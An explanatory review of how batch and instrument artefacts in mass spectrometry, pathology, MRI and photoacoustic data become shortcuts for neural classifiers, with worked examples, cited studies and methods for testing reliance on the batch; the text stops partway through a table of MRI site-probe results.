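# Removing shortcuts caused by batch and instrument artefacts from neural classifiers

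## Batch effects, confounding and shortcuts

Neural classifiers learn from labelled examples to sort measurements into classes, such as tumour types. In medicine and biology, these measurements come from instruments such as mass spectrometers, slide scanners, X-ray machines and MRI scanners. Each measurement reflects the sample, but also the laboratory, the machine and the person who ran it. When most training examples of one disease come from one machine, a classifier can reach high accuracy by recognising the machine, and may then fail on samples from elsewhere.

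A batch is a set of samples that share technical conditions, such as laboratory, site, instrument, operator, reagent lot or run. A batch effect is a systematic difference between batches caused by those conditions. An artefact is any pattern in the data that the measurement conditions produced. The signal of interest is the property that the label should track, such as the biology that distinguishes breast tumours from ovarian ones. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label can change in other data.

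### Where batch effects come from

Artefacts can arise at many steps of imaging mass spectrometry. A technician cuts a slice of tissue a few micrometres thick, mounts it on a slide and sprays it with a chemical matrix. A laser fires at one spot after another, knocking molecules out as ions, and a detector counts the ions at each mass-to-charge ratio (m/z). The counts for each spot form a mass spectrum, in which peaks mark particular molecules.

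Nearly every step of a mass spectrometry imaging experiment can vary. Sparre and Jensen (2026), in *Batch correction for large-scale mass spectrometry imaging experiments*, point to cutting, because tissue texture affects slice thickness, and suspect that the enzyme treatment that breaks proteins into measurable fragments works differently from batch to batch. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Control Standards for Batch Effect Evaluation and Correction*, also list the degradation of molecules while the section dries, uneven spraying, changes in the laser, and matrix buildup at the detector.

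The variation can be large even when the chemistry stays fixed. Huang and colleagues put spots of gelatin with a known dose of a drug on nine slides and measured three slides a day for three days, so every spot should have given the same signal. The standard deviation of the signal was 38% of its mean on the first day, 18% on the third, and 32% across all three days. Dividing each spectrum by its total ion count, a common normalisation, reduced the figure across days only to 26%. Dividing by the signal of an isotope-labelled copy of the drug in the same spot reduced it to below 12%, but a tissue spectrum does not have a labelled counterpart for each of its peaks.

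Other sources affect a whole spectrum at once. The baseline is a slowly varying background under the peaks, and its height can drift between runs. Detectors also differ in how much random electronic noise they add. Calibration converts the instrument's readings into m/z, so a calibration error moves every peak. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, found peaks about 2.5% out of place in one public set of spectra and 3.9% in another, although the instrument was nominally accurate to a few tenths of a percent. They suspected a mistake in exporting the files, which had kept the default calibration.

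*Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology* (Schmitt, Maron and colleagues, 2021) lists sectioning, fixation, staining, mounting and the scanner as sources of batch effects in pathology slides. For MRI and CT, *Image harmonization* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the acquisition protocol, magnet strength, manufacturer, slow drift, operators, and hardware or software upgrades in the middle of a long study. Software matters because a program reconstructs the image from raw signals, and a new version can change the image's sharpness or texture even when the patient has not changed.

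### What a neural classifier computes

A neural network is a chain of numerical steps, called layers, that contain adjustable numbers called parameters. Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, trained networks to tell breast from ovarian cancer by mass spectra. A spectrum goes in as a vector and two raw scores come out, one for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the class with the higher logit wins. A function called softmax turns logits z₁ and z₂ into probabilities:

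p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂), p₂ = 1 − p₁

Logits of 2 for breast and 0 for ovary, for example, give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The training loss measures how badly the network does on the training set. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over all examples. In the example just given, the loss is 0.13 if the tumour is a breast tumour and 2.13 if it is ovarian. Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the average. The loss depends only on the probabilities and the labels, so a raised baseline lowers it as much as a peak from a tumour protein does if both improve the probabilities equally.

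A penalty term is a second quantity that the designer adds to the loss:

total = loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty, and training gives up some fit to the labels in exchange for a lower penalty. Many penalties against shortcuts act on either the embedding or a relevance map. The embedding is the vector of internal features that the network computes from an input, usually read just before the last layer. A relevance map scores how much each input value contributed to one classification, often by tracing the logit back through the layers. For a spectrum, the map is a curve over m/z that is high where the input contributed most to the classification.

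Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when the classes differ in size. If 90 of 100 spectra come from breast tumours, answering "breast" every time scores 90%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each class:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP and FN are the numbers of samples from one class that the classifier gets right and wrong, and TN and FP are the same counts for the other class. Always answering "breast" now scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

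AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive sample gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC does not depend on a cut-off between the classes, it can hide batch effects. If a new scanner raises every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking of patients on that scanner and their AUROC stay the same, but a fixed cut-off now labels healthy people as ill. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *When More is Less* that AUROC does not capture such differences between sites. They divide chest X-rays into groups by hospital and diagnosis and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy of any group.

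### How a technical difference comes to predict the label

A batch effect need not carry any information about the label. Suppose that laboratory A's spectrometer has a slightly higher baseline than laboratory B's, and that each laboratory measures 100 tumours. If both receive 50 breast and 50 ovarian tumours, the height of the baseline reveals the laboratory and nothing about the tumour. Now suppose that the hospital next to laboratory A specialises in breast cancer:

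| Partial confounding | Breast | Ovarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A (high baseline) | 80 | 20 |
| Laboratory B (low baseline) | 20 | 80 |

The rule "high baseline means breast" classifies 160 of the 200 tumours correctly without using any biology. The spectrometers are the same as before, but the change in the mix of patients has created a statistical link between batch and label in the training data. This link is called confounding. The 160 tumours that follow it are aligned cases, and the 40 that don't are misaligned cases.

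| Complete confounding | Breast | Ovarian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory A (high baseline) | 100 | 0 |
| Laboratory B (low baseline) | 0 | 100 |

Confounding is complete when every batch contains only one class. The baseline rule is then always right, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether the baseline or the biology separates the classes.

The phi coefficient puts a number on the link. For a table with a and b in the upper row and c and d in the lower row,

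φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

It is 0 when both batches have the same mix of classes and 1 or −1 when the batch completely determines the class. The partly confounded table gives (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / 10,000 = 0.6, and the completely confounded one gives (100 × 100 − 0) / 10,000 = 1.

The degree of confounding depends on which technical condition is treated as the batch. Etmann and colleagues had tissue from 99 patients with breast cancer and 84 with ovarian cancer, set into four blocks that each held small cores from many patients. Laboratories in Bremen and Trier both measured all four blocks. Bremen contributed 5,230 breast and 6,777 ovarian spectra, and Trier contributed 3,479 and 4,621. These counts give a φ of about 0.006 between laboratory and tumour type, which is almost no association. But two of the blocks held only breast tissue and the other two only ovarian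 tissue. If the block is the batch, confounding is complete, and a classifier could use any trace of a particular block's preparation or measurement to predict the tumour type.

Run order was confounded with disease in a well-known attempt to detect ovarian cancer from blood serum. Baggerly and colleagues report that in one set of high-resolution spectra, the instrument processed all the healthy controls before all the cancers, then broke down and distorted mainly the later spectra. The group that produced the data had announced 100% sensitivity and specificity, meaning no missed cancers and no false alarms. In another set of serum spectra from the same group, 18 m/z values picked at random separated cancers from controls almost perfectly, which would be unlikely if only a few cancer proteins differed between them. The group replied that the run order was planned and that they had never claimed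 to have randomised it in that experiment. That answers a charge of carelessness, but run order could still explain the perfect scores as well as disease could.

Confounding matters only if a network can read the batch from the data, and often it can. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to recognise technical conditions from melanoma slides. When two scanners had digitised the same slides, a network told the scanners apart with a balanced accuracy of 100%. It identified which of four institutions a slide came from with 97.9%, although all four sets had gone through the same type of scanner. The year of preparation was harder to identify, with balanced accuracies between 56% and 84% for slides made two years apart. They recommend balancing the classes across every known batch variable, which brings φ to 0, so that using the batch to predict the class no longer lowers the training loss.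 They also concede that nobody can balance for everything, and some conditions go unrecorded.

### Noise, shift and shortcut

In *Revisiting batch effect correction*, Harrar and Shaham (2026) write a measurement as x = f(s, t), where s is the sample's biological state and t is its batch, and assume that s and t are independent. Adding a random term ε, so that x = f(s, t, ε), helps distinguish three problems that people often confuse.

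Noise, ε, is random variation unrelated to the label. In a small training set, some of it will correlate with the label by chance, and a network can fit those correlations. More data fixes this, because for a feature unrelated to the label, the φ that arises by chance is typically around 1/√n for n independent samples, or about 0.1 with a hundred samples and 0.01 with ten thousand.

A shift is a change in t between training and use, so that the same biology looks different to the classifier. It can cause errors even if batch and label were unrelated in training. Shaham, Stanton and colleagues (2018), in *Removal of Batch Effects using Distribution-Matching Residual Networks*, measured blood cells from the same two patients on two days and compared the days using a standard distance between distributions. After the usual normalisation, the two days were 0.56 to 0.70 apart, while two random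 draws from a single day were 0.12 to 0.13 apart. Training a classifier on more cells from the first day would not show it how the second day's measurements differ.

A shortcut requires both that s and t are linked in the training data, which breaks the independence that Harrar and Shaham assume, and that the classifier relies on the trace of t. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this distinction by treating a spurious correlation as a property of the dataset and a shortcut as a property of the trained model. A confounded table therefore shows that a network may learn a shortcut, but whether a given network has done so must be tested separately.

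More data from the same batches does not change the link. If every cell of the partly confounded table is multiplied by a thousand, φ is still 0.6 and the baseline rule is still right 80% of the time. The misaligned cases grow from 40 to 40,000, which gives correction methods more to work with, but they still carry only a fifth of the weight in the average loss. The completely confounded table still has no misaligned cases after the same multiplication.

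Adding training data from a new batch can help or hurt. Compton and colleagues trained classifiers on chest X-rays from one hospital, then added a second hospital's images and tested on both. Disease rates differed widely between the collections (fluid in the lungs appeared in 26% of images in one and 1.2% in another), so merging two of them created a link between hospital and diagnosis. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included images from the added hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for cases that fit the link between hospital and diagnosis and fell for cases that went against it, as would be expected if the classifiers were using the hospital as a shortcut.

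In the tumour study, shift and shortcut probably occurred together. Etmann and colleagues trained ordinary networks on one laboratory's spectra and tested them on other patients' spectra from the other laboratory, where balanced accuracy was 37.3%. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters that discourages fitting noise, did not help, and they concluded that the cause was a true shift between the laboratories, possibly along with spurious links from the separate blocks. The score supports this conclusion, because a network that had only memorised noise should score near 50%. A score well below that suggests the networks had learned a pattern whose link to the label reversed between the laboratories.

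## How training turns an instrument difference into a decision rule

In a confounded training set, both the signal of interest and the trace of the batch help predict the label. Using either one lowers the loss in the same way, so the rule with the lowest loss normally uses both.

### The best rule for the training data

Suppose a single number, x, captures all the tumour biology in a spectrum. Within each class, x is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is +0.5 for breast tumours and −0.5 for ovarian tumours. The baseline gives a second number, b, which is +1 in laboratory A and −1 in laboratory B. The two classes are equally common in the training data, where 90% of breast tumours come from laboratory A and 90% of ovarian tumours come from laboratory B, so φ is 0.8. Within each class, x and b are independent.

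The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of breast cancer divided by the probability of ovarian cancer. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The biology contributes the difference between the logarithms of the two bell curves at x:

((x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²) / 2 = x

The batch contributes ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20, with a plus sign for laboratory A and a minus sign for laboratory B. The best possible rule for the training data is therefore

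log-odds = x + 2.20 × b

Since x rarely goes beyond 2.5 in either direction, the laboratory usually decides the answer. The rule gets 99.7% of aligned cases right. A breast tumour measured in laboratory B needs an x above 2.20 to be classified correctly, and only 4.5% of breast tumours have one. Overall accuracy then depends on how many aligned cases the test data contain:

| Cases where batch and label agree | Best training rule | Signal alone |
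| --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 69% |
| 50%, no link | 52% | 69% |
| 10%, link reversed | 14% | 69% |

The average training loss is 0.58 using the signal alone, 0.33 using the batch alone and 0.28 using both. Dropping the batch would about double the loss, so more training or a better optimiser would only bring the network closer to the rule that uses both, which fails on other data. The batch term of 2.20 matches the odds in the training data but not in other data, so shortcut learning can also be read as miscalibration.

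A stronger biological signal reduces the errors caused by the batch. With class means of +2 and −2, the batch still contributes 2.20, but the biological term, 4x, usually outweighs it, so the best rule for the training data classifies 93% of misaligned cases correctly. If the signal separated the classes perfectly, the batch would add no information and the best rule would ignore it.

### Why training leans on shortcuts when the signal would suffice

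Trained classifiers often use a shortcut even when another feature fully determines the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. The visible hair determines the label, yet classifiers also use the person's gender. A rule based on hair alone would fit the training data, so the shortcut must come from how training arrives at one rule among those that fit.

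Most of the proofs concern linear classifiers, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. An example's margin is the size of its score, taken as positive if the example is classified correctly and negative if not. When one weighted sum separates the training classes perfectly, many others do too. Gradient descent on the usual loss then moves towards one of them, the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

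*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies deliberately easy tasks. The signal determines the label, the signal's distribution never changes, and the shortcut takes only two values, which are independent of the signal within each class. In the simplest of these tasks, the signal also takes only two values, and the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. On images, the classifier does use the shortcut, because separating more images takes larger weights. The paper reports this growth in weights for handwritten digits and small photographs, and assumes it in the proof.

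The growth makes the shortcut cheap. A classifier can separate all the examples by the signal, which takes large weights. Or it can let the shortcut handle the aligned cases and use the signal only for the few misaligned ones, which takes much smaller weights. Let r be the size of the signal weights needed for the misaligned cases alone, divided by the size needed for all cases. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

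1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the score of an aligned example by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1. As misaligned cases become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper bound falls to zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that stopping training early can leave a classifier relying on the shortcut, even in data where the max-margin classifier would ignore it. At the start of training, every example pulls on the weights about equally. If 90% of cases are aligned, the shortcut gets a net push of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of its size. Later steps could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The shortcut's contribution relative to the signal declines only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million halves it. To test this on neural networks, they copied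 the aligned images in a balanced dataset until they outnumbered the misaligned ones ten to one. The networks then relied more on the shortcut, even though copying leaves the max-margin solution unchanged.

Puli and colleagues showed that a linear classifier can rely more on a shortcut than on a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Their inputs had 300 dimensions: the label itself, a shortcut that agreed with it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 dimensions of random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the classifier scored 100% on the training data but below 40% when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut to classify the training examples where the shortcut matched the label, and had memorised the rest by their noise. They also proved that this happens with high probability if mismatched examples are few, the noise has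 enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. The result holds even when there are more examples than weights, so it does not depend on the model being oversized.

A baseline shift can easily be large in this sense. For example, suppose it adds 0.1 to the intensity at each of 10,000 m/z values. As a vector, the shift has length 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, while a tumour protein may change only a few peaks. A difference too slight to notice at any one peak can therefore dominate the early steps of training.

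Puli and colleagues blame the tendency of training to maximize margins, because a classifier that gives every example the same margin would use only the signal in their task. They changed the loss to discourage very large margins, and worst-group accuracy rose on all three benchmarks they tried. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, it rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the version of the loss.

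The max-margin tendency cannot be the whole explanation, though. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved for linear networks that the shortcut can still dominate when a penalty limits the margins. They assumed that the data form clusters and that most examples belong to clusters that fit the shortcut. The two results are compatible because the signal in Puli and colleagues' task has no scatter, which makes equal margins possible, whereas Lim and colleagues let examples vary within each cluster. Tumour spectra vary in this way too, so controlling margins may help less with spectra than Puli and colleagues' proof suggests.

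Nonlinear networks are also biased towards features that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease availability. Hermann and colleagues increased a feature's availability by making it larger or repeating it across the input. Networks relied more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time when the less accurate feature was 64 times as large, and this preference was stronger in deeper networks. The paper's proof, which relies on several approximations, shows that linear networks have no such bias but that wide networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear element, do. The inputs in that proof contain only the two features, whereas Puli and colleagues' proof depends on noise that the classifier can memorise. This difference probably explains why Hermann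 and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased and Puli and colleagues did not.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proves that training favours the shortcut when every step uses the whole training set, and favours the signal when every step uses a small random sample. The proof assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, smaller samples reduced reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images increased it. Noisy measurements may therefore encourage shortcuts even when the noise is unrelated to the label.

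Tuning weight decay in the usual way can increase a classifier's reliance on instrument artefacts. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses linear regression with a penalty on large weights, in a setting where the true rule uses only the signal. Without the penalty, and with enough data, the fitted rule does not rely on the spurious feature on average. Adding the penalty creates reliance because spreading the weight over two correlated features keeps the weights small. The penalty strength that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance. Anyone who tunes weight decay on spectra from the training laboratories may therefore choose a value that strengthens the shortcut, which is consistent with weight decay's failure to help in the tumour study.

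A network that relies on a shortcut can still learn some of the signal. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained an image network on the bird photographs while reducing the share of misaligned cases from half to none. Accuracy fell from 98% to 34% on landbirds over water, and from 84% to 22% on waterbirds over land. A rule based only on the background would have scored 0% on both, so the network had learned something about birds even under complete confounding.

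### Technical conditions that networks can read

These accounts matter for medical data because networks can often identify the batch, as the melanoma slides showed. Schmitt and colleagues kept training short in that study to find which variables a network learns first, and the scanner and the institution stood out. The results for preparation year were less consistent. Within one institute, the network distinguished 2015 slides from 2017 slides far better than 2016 slides from 2018 slides. Sudden changes, such as a new staining protocol, would explain this better than slow fading of the slides.

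In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (2023), Souza, Wilms and colleagues trained networks to identify which of 41 sites a brain MRI scan came from, using 1,880 scans collected for research on Parkinson's disease. The networks were 85% accurate, and accuracy stayed at 85% after the brightness distribution of every scan was matched to a reference. The researchers then replaced the scans with maps that contain no brightness values, only how much each brain region had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain, and accuracy was still 54%. When they divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites, accuracy fell to the chance level of about 10%.

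The 54% may partly reflect differences between the participants as well as between the machines. Sites recruited people of different ages and with different rates of disease. Age and disease both affect brain shape, and Souza and colleagues found that both contributed to the network's success on those maps. Their experiment showed that a network can identify the site, but it did not test whether a Parkinson's classifier would use that information.

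### Four photoacoustic devices of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether networks can identify the device and whether disease classifiers then use that information. In photoacoustic imaging, short laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound, which the device turns into an image of where the tissue absorbed light. The researchers examined four devices of the same model, the MSOT Acuity Echo.

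Measurements in a water tank showed that three of the devices differed in the signal from the probe's membrane, the thermal noise of the sensors and the laser energy at each wavelength. Images of patients' legs showed further differences between device 2 and the fourth device, called device 1. Device 1's images had ring-shaped patterns from electrical interference and streaks from four broken sensors. Device 2's images had other streaks because every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

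The team tried to remove these fingerprints in five steps:

- realigning the early sensors
- filtering out interference in the outer sensors
- averaging eight consecutive frames
- filling in for broken sensors from their neighbours
- moving the skin to the same depth in every image

The corrections reduced the statistical dependence between image and device from 0.440 to 0.189, on a scale from 0 to 1, and barely changed the dependence between image and disease, which went from 0.045 to 0.043. They removed much of the artefact and little of the disease signal, but the images still carried more information about the device than about the disease.

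A network could still distinguish devices 1 and 2 with an AUROC of 1.0 on 64 people it had not seen in training. With six wavelengths, the AUROC was still 0.98 when the image was cropped to a patch of tissue measuring 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the original area. With a single wavelength, it fell from 1.0 on the full image to 0.89 on patches of 6 by 6 millimetres and 0.74 on the smallest patches. The fingerprint is therefore spread through the tissue, and cropping out the visibly faulty regions would not remove it.

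The researchers then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The full dataset covered 142 healthy people and 153 patients. Each training set had 96 people, with 48 from each device and 48 patients in total. Only the association between device and disease varied, so differences between the resulting classifiers come from that association. At φ = 0, each device contributed 24 patients and 24 healthy people. At φ = 0.25, one device contributed 30 patients and 18 healthy people, and the other contributed 18 patients and 30 healthy people.

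Classifiers trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger link, but their AUROC dropped steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Those trained at φ = 0 performed about equally well at every link strength. Bender and colleagues also compared sensitivity (the share of patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy people cleared) between devices. The gaps were close to zero at φ = 0, already evident at 0.25, and grew as the link strengthened. Under complete confounding, both gaps reached their maximum of 1 because the classifier labelled everyone on one device ill and everyone on the other healthy.

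The worked example would predict large gaps from a modest link. The disease was hard to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77, which is close to the 0.76 for the invented signal with means of ±0.5. For a signal that weak, the best training rule at φ = 0.25 already has a sensitivity of 84% in one batch and 50% in the other. Birds are much easier to recognise than diseased arteries, which may be why the bird classifiers kept some of the signal under complete confounding and these classifiers kept none that affected their answers.

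Activation maps, a type of relevance map, showed which parts of the image the classifiers relied on. At φ = 0, these were mainly the central tissue, where the disease should be visible. As the link grew stronger, the highlighted areas moved to the noisy, deeper parts of the image and to pixels above the skin, where there is no tissue. Under complete confounding, the maps showed an arc that matched the interference pattern, which the corrections were supposed to have reduced.

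Balancing the training data stopped the classifiers from using the device, but the device could still be identified from the network's layers. Even at φ = 0, the early layers carried more information about the device than about the disease, and the disease became more prominent only in the deeper layers. Once φ exceeded 0.25 in either direction, the device dominated the final layer as well. This supports Schmitt and colleagues' advice to balance classes across batches, although discarding people to reach balance leaves less data, which can make predictions noisier.

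The disease experiment compared only two devices, which were different versions of the same device model, so some of the fingerprint may come from the version rather than the individual machine. The team also used only one method of reconstructing images, and others might leave weaker traces. However, the shortcut reappeared with a second, quite different type of network. Bender and colleagues warn that single-device studies face the same risk when they enrol groups one after the other, because sensors wear out and software changes. Run order posed the same problem in the ovarian serum data.

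## Testing whether a classifier depends on the batch

The best training rule from the worked example, log-odds = x + 2.20 × b, looks accurate as long as the link between laboratory and tumour type stays the same. A test can reveal that the rule depends on the laboratory only if that link is different in the test samples.

### Ways of dividing the data

A random split assigns each measurement to the training or test set by chance. It can expose a network that has memorised noise, as long as the measurements are independent. Spectra from different spots of one tumour are not independent. When they fall in both sets, a network that recognises the tumour can repeat the label it learned in training. Ebbert and Della Corte (2025), in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, cite evidence that performance can look up to 41% better when image patches from the same patient appear in both sets.

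Splitting by patient prevents this by putting all of a person's measurements in the same set. But both sets still contain measurements from every batch, so the link between batch and label is the same in both. The rule from the worked example would still score 90%, compared with 69% for a rule that uses only the signal, so anyone choosing between them by score would pick the wrong one.

A held-out-batch test uses samples from a laboratory, site or instrument that contributed no training data. This comes closest to how people will use the classifier. The score can fall because of either shift or a shortcut, but the test doesn't show which, and it can miss a shortcut. Suppose a third laboratory sends equal numbers of breast and ovarian tumours. If its baseline lies halfway between those of laboratories A and B, b is 0, so the batch term vanishes and the rule scores 69%, the same as the signal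 alone. If its baseline matches laboratory A's, the rule classifies nearly every tumour as breast and scores 52%. Because the result depends on which laboratory is held out, it is better to hold out several in turn.

A test set with a balanced table isolates the effect of the shortcut. Its samples come from the training batches. The instruments are therefore familiar, but knowing the batch no longer helps because each batch has the same mix of classes. The rule's score falls from 90% to 52%. Its use of the batch explains the fall, unless the misaligned patients are also harder to diagnose for medical reasons. When misaligned cases are scarce, a balanced test set takes a large share of them away from training. Setting aside 10 tumours from each cell of the partly confounded table leaves 70, 10, 10 and 70 for training, which raises φ in the training set from 0.6 to 0.75.

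A reversed table makes misaligned cases the majority, and the rule's accuracy drops to 14%. Accuracy this far below 50% points to a shortcut, as did the 37.3% in the tumour study. Bender and colleagues tested their photoacoustic classifiers across the whole range, from the link in the training data to its reverse. Reporting accuracy separately for aligned cases (99.7% here) and misaligned cases (4.5%) gives the same information, because the accuracy for any mix is a weighted average of the two.

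Neither table can be made when batch and class are completely confounded. In the tumour study, a test could balance the two laboratories but not the tissue blocks, so no split of the spectra could show whether the networks recognised the blocks.

Another test keeps the tissue the same and changes only the artefact. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) digitally recoloured slides to imitate four real staining conditions. They ran 306 classifiers for a genetic feature of bowel cancer on slides from 738 patients. AUROC varied between the original and recoloured slides by 0.007 to 0.079, depending on the classifier. Classifiers with a higher AUROC varied only slightly less (correlation −0.22), so AUROC was a poor guide to stability.

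If a classifier's output changes when an image of the same tissue is recoloured, the recolouring must have caused the change. This test works even when batch and class are completely confounded, but only for artefacts that someone knows how to simulate. With mass spectra, one could raise the baseline or stretch the m/z scale and see whether the predicted tumour type changes.

### The 2012 ADHD study

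Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani (2012), in *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects*, showed how much the choice of split can matter. They tried to distinguish people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from controls, using data that eight centres had pooled for a competition. The data covered 923 people, 62% of them controls. Some people had several functional MRI recordings, so there were 1,339 examples. The mix of diagnoses varied between centres. One had 89 controls and 8 patients, and another had 26 controls and 22 patients.

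Their most accurate classifier combined personal details such as age and IQ, structural brain scans, a measure of local brain activity, and a code for the centre and the person. They tested it with three splits. The balanced accuracies below follow from their counts of right and wrong answers:

| Split | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Log Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 80% | 78% | 147.8 |
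| By person | 67% | 64% | 24.5 |
| By centre | 50% | 46% | 0.04 |

The Bayes factor compares how probable the results are if predictions and diagnoses are related with how probable they are if the two are unrelated. A logarithm near 0 means the results are about equally probable either way. There was therefore no evidence that the classifier could detect ADHD at new centres, where always answering "control" would have been more accurate.

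The code for centre and person predicted the diagnosis without any brain data. Its log Bayes factor was 12.2 under the random split and 10.4 under the split by person, which Olivetti and colleagues treat as very strong evidence. Including this code among the inputs made the shortcut easier to learn than in most studies. The drop at new centres may also partly reflect differences between scanners. The researchers do not conclude that brain scans contain no information about ADHD, since other features or classifiers might have found some.

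### Choosing a penalty on data from the training laboratories

The choice of split also affects any method that discourages shortcuts. People usually pick the penalty weight, λ, that scores best on a validation set, which is data kept out of training for this purpose. If the validation set comes from the training laboratories, the shortcut works there too. Suppose that a penalty reduces the weight on the batch in the worked example and leaves the biological term alone:

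| Weight on the batch | Validation in the training laboratories (90% aligned) | Balanced table | Reversed table (10% aligned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.20 (no penalty) | 90% | 52% | 14% |
| 1.00 | 87% | 62% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 81% | 67% | 53% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Validation accuracy is highest, at 90%, with no penalty, and it falls with every step that makes the classifier more reliable elsewhere. The same can happen when all the training data come from one laboratory, because run order or tissue block can be confounded with the label there. This matters for Deep Relevance Regularization (DRR), which Etmann and colleagues proposed for tumour spectra, because users must choose how strongly to penalise relevance maps that are not sparse.

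*Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, describes how a model usually does well in internal validation and then worse at another institution. To avoid this, one can choose λ on one held-out batch and report the score on another, but that takes at least three batches. With only two laboratories, tuning on the second leaves no independent test. One can instead tune on balanced validation data from the training laboratories if there are enough misaligned cases.

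### What a probe for the batch can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the batch from the raw data or from an embedding. It needs only the batch labels, whereas balanced and reversed tables need samples with particular combinations of batch and class label.

Gonschorek, Oesterle and colleagues (2026), in *A large-scale dataset of functional mouse ganglion cell layer responses*, probed recordings, made over nine years, of how more than 80,000 cells in the mouse retina respond to light. One probe identified with 59.6% accuracy which of three setups had recorded a response, against 33.3% by chance, so the team limited its later probes to one setup. Another probe predicted whether a mouse was young or old with 59.0% accuracy, against 50% by chance, but this result weakened when the probe was tested on recordings by an experimenter who had contributed no training data. The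 team concluded that the apparent age signal came largely from differences between experimenters, so a probe for a biological property can also rely on a shortcut.

A probe can recover the batch from an embedding even when the disease classifier does not use it. If an embedding contains both x and b from the worked example, a probe can identify the laboratory perfectly, but a classifier that computes its log-odds from x alone ignores it. Bender and colleagues' networks trained at φ = 0 were close to this case. The device could still be identified from their layers, but their errors hardly depended on it.

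Ebbert and Della Corte found a similar pattern among seven pathology encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn images into embeddings for other classifiers to use. They took patches from nine prostate biopsy slides, each from a different patient. The slide was easiest to identify from HistoEncoder's embeddings, at 90.3% against 11.1% by chance. HistoEncoder also gave the best tumour grading on slides left out of training, at 59.7%. The figures for Virchow2, another encoder, were 81.0% and 47.2%. Nine slides are too few for a firm ranking, and HistoEncoder's developers had trained it on prostate tissue, so it may capture more of the relevant biology.

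A failed probe is not proof of safety either. A linear probe can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find.

### Site information in brain MRI

A high probe score on a trained network also doesn't show that the information came from training. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, tested this on brain scans from two collections of autism studies. ABIDE-I had 546 people from six sites. ABIDE-II had 989 people from 15 sites, and the main comparison used six of those sites, none of which had contributed to ABIDE-I.

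Rahbar compared three copies of the same network. One came pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and another on CT scans, while the third had random weights and no training at all. Probes at five depths of each network predicted the site, sex, autism diagnosis and age. For properties with K categories, the score was

d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

with negative values set to 0, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. With six sites, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 96%. For age, the score was R², the share of the variation that the probe explained. The site scores at the deepest layer were:

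| Input to the probe | ABIDE-I | ABIDE-II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained network | 0.956 | 0.88 |
| Network pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 | 0.87 |
| Network pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 | 0.79 |

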